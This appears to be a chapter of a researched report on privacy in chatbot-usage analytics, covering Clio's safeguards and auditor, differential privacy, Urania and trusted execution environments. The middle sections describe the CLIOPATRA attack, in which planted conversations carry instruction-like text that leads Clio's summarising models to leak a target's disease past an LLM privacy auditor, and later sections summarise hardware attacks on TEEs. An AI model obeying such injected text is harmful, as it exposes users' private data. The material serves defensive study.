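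Anthropic replied that the scientists had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviews were also complete texts, which reveal far more than a table of counts. For the clinic vendor, the lesson applies mainly to how it stores its de-identified letters. Anyone who can open them could probably identify some of the patients, so access to them still needs to be restricted.

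### Descriptions that repeat a detail

Cluster descriptions fall somewhere between full texts and counts. Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage of Clio. They had a model (the "auditor") rate text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. A rating of 2 means that the text points to a particular organisation or community, and a rating of 3 means that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues treated only 1 and 2 as private. They began with 5,000 conversations:

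| What the auditor read | Ratings |
|---|---|
| The original conversations | About 10% rated 1 or 2 |
| Clio's summary of each conversation | About 1.5% rated 1 or 2 |
| Clio's descriptions of clusters | Almost all rated 5, a few rated 4, none lower |

They also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% of them correctly. With a 2% error rate, the auditor can't precisely measure a rate as low as 1.5%, so the figure for summaries is only a rough guide. Analysts don't see those summaries, though, and the result was much better for the cluster descriptions, which they do see.

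That result depends on how well the auditor detects private details. Clio uses the same auditor to remove unsafe clusters, so any kind of detail it misses would reach the analyst and still count as a success in the test. The 5,000 conversations were also ordinary traffic that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with.

Pham and colleagues tested the auditor and Clio's summary prompt with their ambiguous names. The summaries leaked 3.9% of the names on average. When the conversation also contained text that read like an instruction, the rate rose to 18.2%, and to 35.4% for names resembling minerals. Users could cause such leaks unintentionally, since people give chatbots instructions all the time. The auditor gave summaries that leaked a name after such text an average rating of 2.3, low enough for Clio to reject, but those with mineral-like names averaged 3.4, high enough to pass.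 An analyst would see a leaked name only if it also got from the summary into the description of a whole cluster. Pham and colleagues found that the published prompt for describing clusters doesn't tell the model to leave out private information, although Tamkin and colleagues wrote that it did.

### Counts recovered by subtraction

A company that publishes only numbers avoids leaks of this kind, but readers may still be able to work out the small numbers it hides. Suppose the vendor reports 40 wrong doses in a county with twelve practices and leaves out the village practice's count because it is too small. If the other eleven counts add up to 39, the missing count must be 1. The vendor could hide a second practice's count, so readers learn only the sum of the two. It would also have to check earlier reports, because a reader could subtract last month's running total from this month's.

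Anthropic gives a similar example from its own data. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. The company considers this harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person. It also draws a new random sample for each study, so subtracting one study's figures from another's reveals little. The clinic vendor grades every letter, so it doesn't have that protection.

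A minimum group size can fail in other ways. If a table shows that all 30 patients on a drug received a wrong dose, it reveals this about each of them, even though 30 is a reasonable group size. An attacker who controls 99 of the 100 accounts in a group knows 99 of the answers and can work out the last one. *CLIOPATRA* raises this second possibility for OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, which published results only for groups of at least 100 users, but the paper's researchers attacked Clio instead and did not try it.

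### Planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, appeared in March 2026 and will be presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In its scenario, an attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of possible diseases, and knows how Clio works, including its minimum cluster size. The attacker can open accounts, send conversations and read the published cluster descriptions, but never sees the logs.

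The attacker sends conversations that resemble the target's so that Clio groups them together. The attacker sends one fewer than the minimum cluster size, so Clio keeps the cluster only if someone else's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain text that Clio's models may follow as an instruction, which would put the target's disease in the cluster description.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added a medical conversation that Claude had written from a synthetic patient record, so they targeted no real patient. They repeated this for 100 such medical conversations, using models from four families to run the copy. The attacker could decline to guess if the descriptions gave no clear answer.

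| Models running the copy of Clio | Attacker named a disease | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the copy that ran on Qwen. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so 17% is probably a better guide to how its own system would do under these conditions. With the clusters, the attacker knew when the answer was reliable, which matters a great deal if they are an employer or a blackmailer. A model that saw no clusters and knew only the age, gender and symptom picked the right disease 22% of the time, but nobody could tell which of its guesses were right.

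The attack also works on other secrets. In 100 invented coding conversations that each contained a secret access key, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys from the copy that ran on Claude. The attacker couldn't recover the other 44 because Claude's first summary had left them out.

Larger datasets make the attack harder, because other people's conversations interfere with the grouping. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy ran on Claude, they recovered the disease in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000, and 2% among 100,000. Even at the largest size, every disease the attacker named was correct. Since 2% is only two targets out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's outside studies were larger again, so the rate there would presumably be even lower. The clinic vendor has more reason to worry than Anthropic, because its chat box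 may collect only a thousand conversations a month.

### Why the safeguards failed together

Stacking safeguards is a sound idea if they fail for unrelated reasons. If four layers each independently miss one leak in ten, only one leak in 10,000 gets through all four. But an attacker can look for a single input that defeats every layer, and Clio's layers shared weaknesses.

Clio's instructions are to leave identifying details out of summaries, but a disease doesn't look like one, and Claude kept it in 49% of the summaries of the test conversations. Grouping is supposed to hide each person among others, but here the attacker had written the other conversations in the group. The rule on minimum group size doesn't detect whether one person is behind most of the conversations and accounts. (The researchers' copy of Clio appears to have counted only conversations, so an attacker on the real system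 would need more accounts.) The models that write the summaries and the descriptions both read text the attacker supplied, so an input that misleads one may also mislead the other.

The final privacy check, in which a model audits the cluster descriptions, missed the remaining leaks. The auditor rejected none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted the right disease, and it gave 58% of them the top rating of 5. Using a more capable model as the auditor didn't help. The auditor's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender are common facts, and that the illnesses were generic.

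That judgement was reasonable based on the text alone, because thousands of people fit the description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer and a bad cough. But the attacker knows that the cluster contains only one conversation they didn't write, which the auditor can't tell from the finished text. This probably explains how the same kind of auditor scored 98% in Anthropic's test, where the private details were things like names, addresses and financial information. Human reviewers would have the same difficulty. In a stealthier version of the attack, at most 15% of the descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, but the attacker still recovered the disease in 25% of cases from the copy that ran on Claude.

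Privacy researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to people who can add their own records, as the privacy consultant Ted notes in *Research highlight*, a blog post about the attack. Ted accepts that Clio may have been safe enough in practice, because Anthropic took random samples and kept the output to itself. But he criticizes Anthropic's 2024 paper for presenting the design as private in itself, without relying on those conditions, which suggested that the output would be safe in other settings too.

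### What the Imperial College audit tested

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) invites more outside researchers to express interest in running studies, although the company hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme. In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from the first three studies along with a threat model, which describes the attackers it intends to resist and what would count as a successful attack.

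The threat model covers four kinds of harm: linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learning one about a small group, and exposing an organisation's private plans. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people can also do harm, even if the attacker can't single out one of them. This would be minor if the cluster were about swimming, but much more serious if it were about leaving a partner. Anthropic assumes that the attacker has read everything the company has published, understands the method, can search the public internet and has the best available AI models.

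A team at Imperial College London received an earlier version of this document and the clusters, and had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to find a violation. The team was well qualified. The lab's director is Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who also worked on RAT-Bench, according to the *Team* page of Imperial's AI Security and Privacy Lab. The testers re-identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the cluster's description had kept phrases specific to that software.

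Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how Claude writes the descriptions. That seems wise, because distinctive phrases could also come from something that fewer people use. Anthropic wrote the public account of the audit itself and gave few details about what the testers tried. Even so, specialists failed for two weeks, which is decent evidence that someone who only reads these clusters would struggle to identify a user.

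The test provides no evidence about planted conversations, because the testers received finished clusters. Anthropic dismissed that attack by argument rather than by testing it. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant conversations or which question the study would ask. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster, and get past both the automated check and the staff who read every description. The company considers the attack possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward".

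The *CLIOPATRA* researchers replied that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that opening the tool to outsiders makes the attack more likely. A researcher on one of the studies knows its question and may know roughly when conversations will be sampled, and the researcher's friends might too. Anthropic's threat model covers a malicious researcher and a person who plants conversations, but only separately. Anthropic dismisses the planter for not knowing the study's design, and the researcher for having no access to the conversations. The threat model doesn't discuss a researcher who opens a few hundred Claude accounts and uses knowledge of the study to plant conversations.

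Random sampling is a stronger defence. If a study samples one conversation in 200, the target's conversation has a 0.5% chance of being included, and the attacker can't raise that chance. The attacker would also have to send almost 10,000 planted conversations to get about 49 into the sample, and because the number drawn would vary by chance, they couldn't ensure that it was exactly one short of the minimum. *CLIOPATRA* notes that malicious users reportedly already send AI services very large numbers of conversations, so sending 10,000 may be practical, but the target's chance of being sampled would still be 0.5%. An attack on one chosen person therefore seems unlikely to succeed at this sampling rate. An attacker willing to accept any victim out of thousands might do better, but *CLIOPATRA* doesn't test that version.

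### A test on the real system

Only Anthropic can settle the question, because only it can run the real pipeline on real traffic. Its staff could create test accounts with invented conversations, each containing a made-up diagnosis. An independent team, only some of whom would know the study's question, would then write the planted conversations. Random sampling would discard most of these conversations and hide any weakness in the later stages, so Anthropic should put both sets directly into the sample and calculate the effect of sampling afterwards. The other safeguards would apply as usual, including the minimum number of accounts and the staff review. The attackers would name a diagnosis only when they felt sure of it, and Anthropic would compare their answers with the true ones and with guesses made without the clusters.

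This would take little computing, since a run on 250,000 conversations costs about $120 at the prices Tamkin and colleagues used. If the minimum cluster size were 50, as in the researchers' copy, an attack on 100 test accounts would need 4,900 planted conversations, about 2% of a run that size. If the attackers recovered nothing from 300 test accounts over three runs, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1%, even for targets certain to be in the sample. If only the attackers who knew the question succeeded, the company would have to vet its outside researchers more strictly or stop giving them free-text descriptions. If the others also succeeded, the published descriptions would need a protection that holds whatever an attacker plants, such as differential privacy.

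## How does differential privacy limit what the results reveal?

The attack on Clio worked because the attacker knew which conversations in a cluster were fake, and Clio's safeguards didn't account for that. Differential privacy makes no assumptions about what an attacker knows. The company adds enough random noise to its results before release to make it hard to tell whether the data included any particular person.

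Imagine two versions of the clinic vendor's data that differ only in whether they contain Mrs Okafor's letter. Call them D and D′. A procedure M, which turns data into published results, is differentially private if every such pair and every set of possible results E satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The inequality means that whatever the vendor publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without her letter. This must hold in both directions, for any patient and any set of other letters, even if an attacker wrote all the others.

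Epsilon (ε) determines how close "almost" is. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that Mrs Okafor is in the data, and then reads the vendor's report. With δ at zero, ε limits how sure the neighbour can become:

| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | The neighbour's 50% can rise to at most | Standard deviation of the noise on a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 14 |
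| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.28 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.14 |

Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and it has to be tiny. For example, a program might publish each of 100,000 letters in full with a probability of one in a million. It satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but it has nearly a 10% chance of publishing at least one letter.

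### Adding noise to a count

Assume for now that each patient contributes at most one letter. Adding or removing a patient then changes the count of wrong doses by at most 1. This maximum change is the count's sensitivity. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of sensitivity/ε, here 1/ε. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) also uses this method. The probability density of noise *z* is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|), so small errors are common and large ones are rare. The standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

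Suppose the true count is 40 with Mrs Okafor's letter and 39 without it, and the vendor publishes 42. The noise must have been 2 with the letter or 3 without it, and noise of 2 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 3. No published number is more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, so the inequality holds.

At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. A count of 10,000 would therefore usually come out between 9,997 and 10,003, which makes no practical difference. A count of 5 would usually come out between 2 and 8, and about one time in seven would be off by at least 2. But a count of 5 is already a poor guide to the underlying error rate, because chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 2.2, which the noise raises to about 2.6.

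Noise also prevents a reader from finding the village practice's exact count by subtraction. A reader who subtracts the other eleven practices' noisy counts from the noisy county total gets the village practice's count plus twelve separate amounts of noise, which together have a standard deviation of almost 5.

### Each release uses some of the budget

If the vendor published the same count every day for 100 days, with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the numbers, shrink the error from 1.4 to 0.14, and work out the exact count. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε values of separate releases. A company therefore sets a privacy budget, a maximum total ε, and divides it among everything it wants to publish.

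Suppose the vendor allows a total ε of 1 for the year and wants monthly reports. If the same patient can appear every month, each report gets an ε of 1/12, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 17. A monthly figure of 40 wrong doses would be nearly useless. If the vendor released a single annual figure instead, the standard deviation would be only 1.4. The vendor could allow a new ε of 1 each January, but a patient who stayed for ten years would accumulate a total ε of 10.

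Some breakdowns use no more ε than a single count. If every patient belongs to one clinic, the vendor can publish a count for each clinic at ε = 1 and keep the total at 1, because each patient affects at most one count. In a breakdown by drug, a patient who takes five drugs can affect five counts, so each count needs five times as much noise to keep the same total. Rounding a noisy count or charting it doesn't increase ε, because neither step uses the letters again.

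### Protecting a person who has many conversations

Most chatbot users have more than one conversation. If the guarantee covers one conversation at ε = 1, a person with twelve conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 12, which allows a ratio of about 163,000. For this reason, protection for the whole user is often the most meaningful kind, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide. The guide describes capping the number of records from each user before the analysis begins.

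Such limits make the results less accurate. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that a company can keep up to K records per user if it adds K times as much noise, or keep one at random and accept some bias. In the clinic example, patients with many letters probably have complicated prescriptions, which the assistant is more likely to get wrong. Keeping one letter per patient would give these patients less weight and make the assistant look safer than it is. Razeghi instead adds up everything a user contributes and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed limit. This uses all the user's records but still under-represents heavy users.

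The vendor also has to decide whose privacy to protect. A guarantee for each patient does little to help a practice hide its own error rate. If a practice can contribute 300 letters, hiding its presence at ε = 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 424.

The phrase "differentially private" therefore means little without ε, δ and the unit of protection. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on assessing such claims.

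### Why free text is harder than counts

One patient can change a count by only 1, but there is no such limit for a paragraph. Suppose only one conversation in the log mentions a lighthouse keeper. Without that conversation, a system would have almost no chance of publishing the words "lighthouse keeper", so the inequality requires the chance to be almost as small with it. A differentially private system therefore can't reliably repeat anything that only one person wrote.

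Adding noise to finished sentences would produce nonsense. Razeghi points out that hiding the conversations from the model that writes the final report isn't enough, because the cluster names and keywords the model sees may also come from private text. Every step that uses the conversations has to be either private itself or hidden from everyone outside. Anthropic's researchers thought Clio's rich descriptions made differential privacy difficult to apply.

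*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Google that uses differential privacy to limit what the results reveal. The system turns conversations into noisy keyword counts, and a model writes descriptions from the keywords alone.

### How Urania works

As in Clio, a model summarises the conversation in which the doctor complains about Mrs Okafor's missing blood test, and software turns the summary into an embedding. Here the summary can have at most 20 words.

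Urania then clusters the conversations. In ordinary k-means, a single unusual conversation can pull a cluster's centre towards itself, as *CLIOPATRA* notes, so Urania uses a version that adds noise when it finds the centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

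A model then takes a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. For the doctor's message it might choose "blood test", "correction" and "medical letter". It can't choose "Okafor", which isn't on the list. Urania counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. One conversation can affect up to five counts, so the noise has a scale of 5/ε.

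The list itself could leak information if it came from private conversations. Liu and colleagues built one list from WildChat, a public dataset. This uses none of the privacy budget, but the list may lack the vocabulary of a specialised product. They also built one from private conversations, including a word only if its noisy count passed a threshold. The clinic vendor could compile its own list from a medical dictionary.

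Finally, a model writes a name and a two-sentence description from the chosen keywords. This model never sees a conversation, so it can't follow an instruction hidden in one. An attacker could still fill a cluster with planted conversations, but the target's conversation would add at most one to the count of any keyword, and the noise would partly hide that difference.

A cluster's description can still be wrong. If noise makes an empty cluster look large enough to keep, Urania gives it random keywords, so an analyst could read about a topic that nobody raised. A model may also add claims that the keywords don't support. These errors could mislead the reader, but they don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Razeghi's system uses a program to check each report against the noisy figures and reject unsupported claims.

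### How good are the descriptions?

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio that they wrote because Anthropic's code wasn't public. They ran both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions, and asked a language model which description better fitted a given conversation. The totals below are the sum of the ε used for clusters, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

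| Privacy setting | Total ε | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania recovered | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% | not tested |
| Very low | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Writing from keywords alone seems to lose few topics, since Urania recovered 91% of them without noise. Most of the loss comes from the noise, which cut the number of clusters from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Even a total ε of 5 is a weak guarantee, since the neighbour's suspicion could still rise from 50% to 99.3%.

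The judge's preference for Urania is surprising. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) suggests that common keywords produce more concise and focused summaries. But when a model scored the descriptions separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judge was choosing between two poor descriptions. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put the conversation in a cluster called "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it in "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human readers might notice this loss of detail more than the judge did.

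Their privacy test is also weak evidence. They invented 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive one in half of the runs. They used a simple attack to detect whether it was included, by looking for a description that resembled it. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that a run with the sensitive conversation looks more suspicious than a run without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania.

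Knop and Liu conclude that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection", but neither this test nor the inequality establishes that. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test used ε = 21, at which the inequality allows a ratio of more than a billion and so guarantees almost no protection. Urania may well resist attacks better than Clio at this setting even so.

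#### Alternatives to private clustering

Google researchers have since tried to avoid the clustering step. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) found that Urania's quality falls rapidly when ε is small. Their system counts keywords across all the conversations, keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and has a model propose topics from them. The model then sorts the conversations into the topics, and the system repeats the process within each one. More noise leaves fewer keywords and broader topics. If no keywords survive, the model invents plausible topics from general knowledge, and a reader may not realise that the private data contributed nothing to them. On a collection of over a million short requests, a run cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

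In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether an analyst could use such results to answer factual questions. They gave an AI agent only the published output and asked it questions about WildChat. The agent answered 6% to 7% correctly with Urania's output and 53% to 63% with output from SHIP, the researchers' own system. SHIP labels each conversation on several attributes, such as the task and the requested format, and publishes a table of invented rows with approximately the same patterns as the real labels.

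The comparison favours SHIP because it had a description of the analysts' needs in advance, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP also did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, so noise was probably not its main source of error. The result is a good reason for the clinic vendor to use most of its privacy budget on fixed questions, such as whether a summary omits a test, and only a little on searching for new ones.

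### Urania on real Gemini conversations

Google has also used Urania on private data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to create or edit images. Nobody on the team looked at a prompt or an image. The analysis produced about 800 clusters, including one about restaurant menus and another about people crying with celebrities in convenience stores. In the clusters that matched social media trends, nearly 80% of conversations involved images of people, and meme formats were among the rarest requests.

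The total ε was at most 0.04, far below the values in the 2025 tests. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference. If each conversation has a probability *q* of entering the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones did, an analysis with a given ε on the sample has a smaller ε for the whole log:

ε for the log = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

Sampling one conversation in 500 would reduce an ε of 3 to just under 0.04. Google can discard most of its conversations and still have millions left. The clinic vendor has too few letters to do the same, and if it grades every letter, its ε isn't reduced.

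The guarantee covers one conversation, although Knop and Liu's article says ε limits the influence of any single user. Someone with 100 image conversations would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 4, which means their conversations could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to 55. Liu and colleagues had left protecting whole users as an open problem.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues also couldn't check the labels against the conversations, so they treat the results as broad directions rather than precise values. Their country rankings need particular caution. Meme requests made up 0.7% of conversations in Pakistan and 0.6% in the Philippines, and that order could reverse if the judge handled one country's languages slightly better than the other's.

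### What gets lost, and what stays exposed

For a safety team, the most serious loss is that the results can leave out rare failures. Suppose the vendor builds its keyword list from private conversations, with five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. Under the rule that Urania uses, a keyword needs a noisy count above 66 to make the list. If 20 doctors a month complained about missing blood tests, "missing test" would almost certainly be left out. If the vendor already suspected the problem, it could count the complaints directly at ε = 1 and get a figure close to 20.

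The noise makes results less useful for small customers than for large ones. With monthly noise of 17, a hospital group with 2,000 flagged summaries would still get a useful figure, but the village practice with five would not. Engineers also lose examples they could quote, so if they learned that wrong frequencies had doubled, they would have to reproduce the fault with fictional letters before they could fix it.

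The noise does not correct the judge's errors. If false flags make the count of wrong doses eleven times too high, as in the earlier example, the noisy count will also be about eleven times too high. Publishing a measure of the judge's accuracy on the private letters would use some of the privacy budget too.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about whole groups. If all 30 patients on a drug received a wrong dose, the published count at ε = 1 would probably be between 27 and 33. Anyone who knew that Mrs Okafor took the drug would conclude that her dose was probably wrong. The guarantee allows this because the count would have been nearly the same without her letter, and the vendor needs to learn this kind of fact. But the conclusion may harm her even if she refused to let the vendor use her letter.

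Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the published results, but it doesn't protect the original letters from someone who steals the database or has its password. Liu and colleagues list central storage and processing by outside companies among the risks that Urania doesn't address. Google's system for Recorder combines noisy counts with protected hardware, which is meant to prevent even Google's own staff from seeing the transcripts.

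## Can a company prove that its own staff cannot look?

The clinic vendor can promise that nobody will open the letters, but an engineer with the database password could still read one, and the clinics would find out only if the vendor told them.

The vendor could instead keep the letters encrypted so that the engineer can't read them. Only the program that grades the letters and releases totals would have the key. But the clinics can't see inside the vendor's servers, so the vendor has to prove to them that no other program has the key.

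### What each safeguard stops

Encrypting the stored letters isn't enough, because the grading program has to decrypt them, and whoever administers a computer can normally inspect its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, and even the operating system can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE disables debugging features such as breakpoints, which an administrator could otherwise use to watch the program run.

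A dishonest engineer could still load the TEE with a program that emails every letter to a private address, and the TEE would protect that program just as well. Attestation stops this. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The clinic's computer checks the signature and sends the letter only if the fingerprint is the one it expects.

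A fingerprint is just a long number, though, so the vendor could publish harmless source code while running something else. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical program file, so anyone can compile the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the running program's.

The vendor might also give eleven clinics the honest program and the village practice a dishonest one. A transparency log, a public list of approved programs, makes this hard to hide. If the clinics' software rejects any program that isn't on the list, the vendor has to publish the dishonest one before using it. The log protects the clinics only if somebody reads the entries, because the vendor can still publish a dishonest program.

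### From the phone to the analyst

Google's Provably Private Insights, announced in October 2025, combines all four safeguards. Google uses the system for its Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

If the user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may select some transcripts for analysis. It encrypts each one and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it, the privacy settings they must use and how many results the transcript may contribute to. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the public log contains both this policy and the software of the key service, which will hold the decryption keys.

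The key service runs in a TEE and keeps the keys only in memory. When another program asks for a key, the service checks that program's attestation against the policy and refuses any program the policy doesn't list. The service also stores a record of how much of the privacy budget Google has used. Google can't reset the budget by wiping this record, because that would also destroy the keys.

In another TEE, a language model reads the transcript and assigns it to a category. Tandon's June 2026 talk at a USENIX computing conference, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of a voice note that mentions a client's name, insurance policy number and address. The model's entire output for that note is "Reminder". The software processes one upload at a time and resets the model between uploads, so an instruction hidden in one recording can't affect how the model labels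 the next.

A final program counts the labels, adds noise to the totals and drops categories that are too rare. Google's analyst sees only the resulting table.

The access policy doesn't specify the question that the model answers. An analyst can rewrite the prompt at any time, which is convenient for grading because rubrics need frequent revision. Even a prompt designed to single out one person would reveal almost nothing, because the noise hides any single upload. But a user who studies the policy learns how much information can leave the TEE, not what Google is asking. Someone who didn't want Google to count arguments between couples couldn't tell from the policy whether it was doing so.

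### What Google has run so far

| Feature | Recorder deployment |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters |
| Hardware | Ordinary processors (CPUs) with AMD's TEE technology, SEV-SNP |
| Privacy setting | ε = 1 per user for the published chart of topics |
| Scale | Up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch, across Google's production uses |

An ε of 1 gives a much stronger privacy guarantee than the settings in Google's 2025 tests of Urania. However, Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee is "per user" only if the user's phone uploads just once in the period that the analysis covers. Google planned to fix this by grouping each user's uploads inside the TEE.

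Google has shown that it can classify private transcripts inside a TEE, but it has not yet shown that it can grade them there. The published results cover only the topics of transcripts, such as notes to self, reminders and business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage give no scores from the LLM judge that could check Recorder's summaries inside the TEE. They list "auto-rating" among the analyses that faster hardware will make possible, and Tandon's talk seven months later still listed it as future work.

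### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the processor. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and Google don't collude, because Google could use the chip maker's signing keys to attest to a program it wasn't running. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on schedule, because the key service relies on Google's clock to decide when keys expire.

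Even if the chip maker is honest, someone with physical access to the server may be able to get past the TEE. In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, a circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory and gives an attacker access to protected data. It worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. A month later, another team published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5.

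TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches the connection between processor and memory can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a summary of the attack, that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations for programs running without protection. On AMD's hardware, they recovered secret signing keys from a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one).

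Researchers have since found more attacks. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device that makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data without detecting the error. Two other attacks on AMD's technology need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that corrupts the processor's internal routing during startup, leaving important protections off. The other, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News reported on both in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

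| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves on AMD's TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A device costing under €50, inside the server | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Equipment costing under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Extracts secret keys |
| DDRop | A device with $159 of parts, and control of the host software | Interferes with protected virtual machines |
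| Mior | Control of the host software | Reads and changes memory, forges attestations |
| Skyfall | Privileged software on the host | Extracts data from protected virtual machines |

AMD and Intel do not promise that their products will protect against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged. According to SecurityWeek, both companies had responded to Battering RAM in the same way, although Intel said a feature on some of its processors offers extra protection. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

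This response makes sense if a customer is worried about outside hackers. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail requires the attacker to take over the core of the operating system and get physical access to the hardware. But Recorder's users want to know whether Google can read their transcripts, and Google owns the buildings and runs the operating systems. Chuang and colleagues observe more generally that chip makers rely on the operator to guard the machine, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

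The attacks that need only software are more worrying in one respect, because an administrator could carry them out from a desk. Whether they would work on Google's servers depends on the servers' processors and firmware. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and a client can normally use attestation to reject machines without those updates. But this check can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the root secret behind attestation on EPYC Milan, one generation of AMD's server processors.

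TEEs still make snooping much harder than a database password does. A curious engineer would have to break into a particular server, probably with help from colleagues, and might leave evidence. A company determined to read the data would face far fewer obstacles.

The clinic vendor may be able to offer stronger proof than Google, because it can rent TEEs from a cloud provider whose data centre its own engineers can't enter to tamper with the hardware. The clinics would still need to know that the machine is in that data centre, and ordinary attestation doesn't show this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. Meta's Private Processing, which runs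 AI features for WhatsApp, was among the affected systems. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of TEEs are adding checks on a machine's location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

### The cost of a better judge

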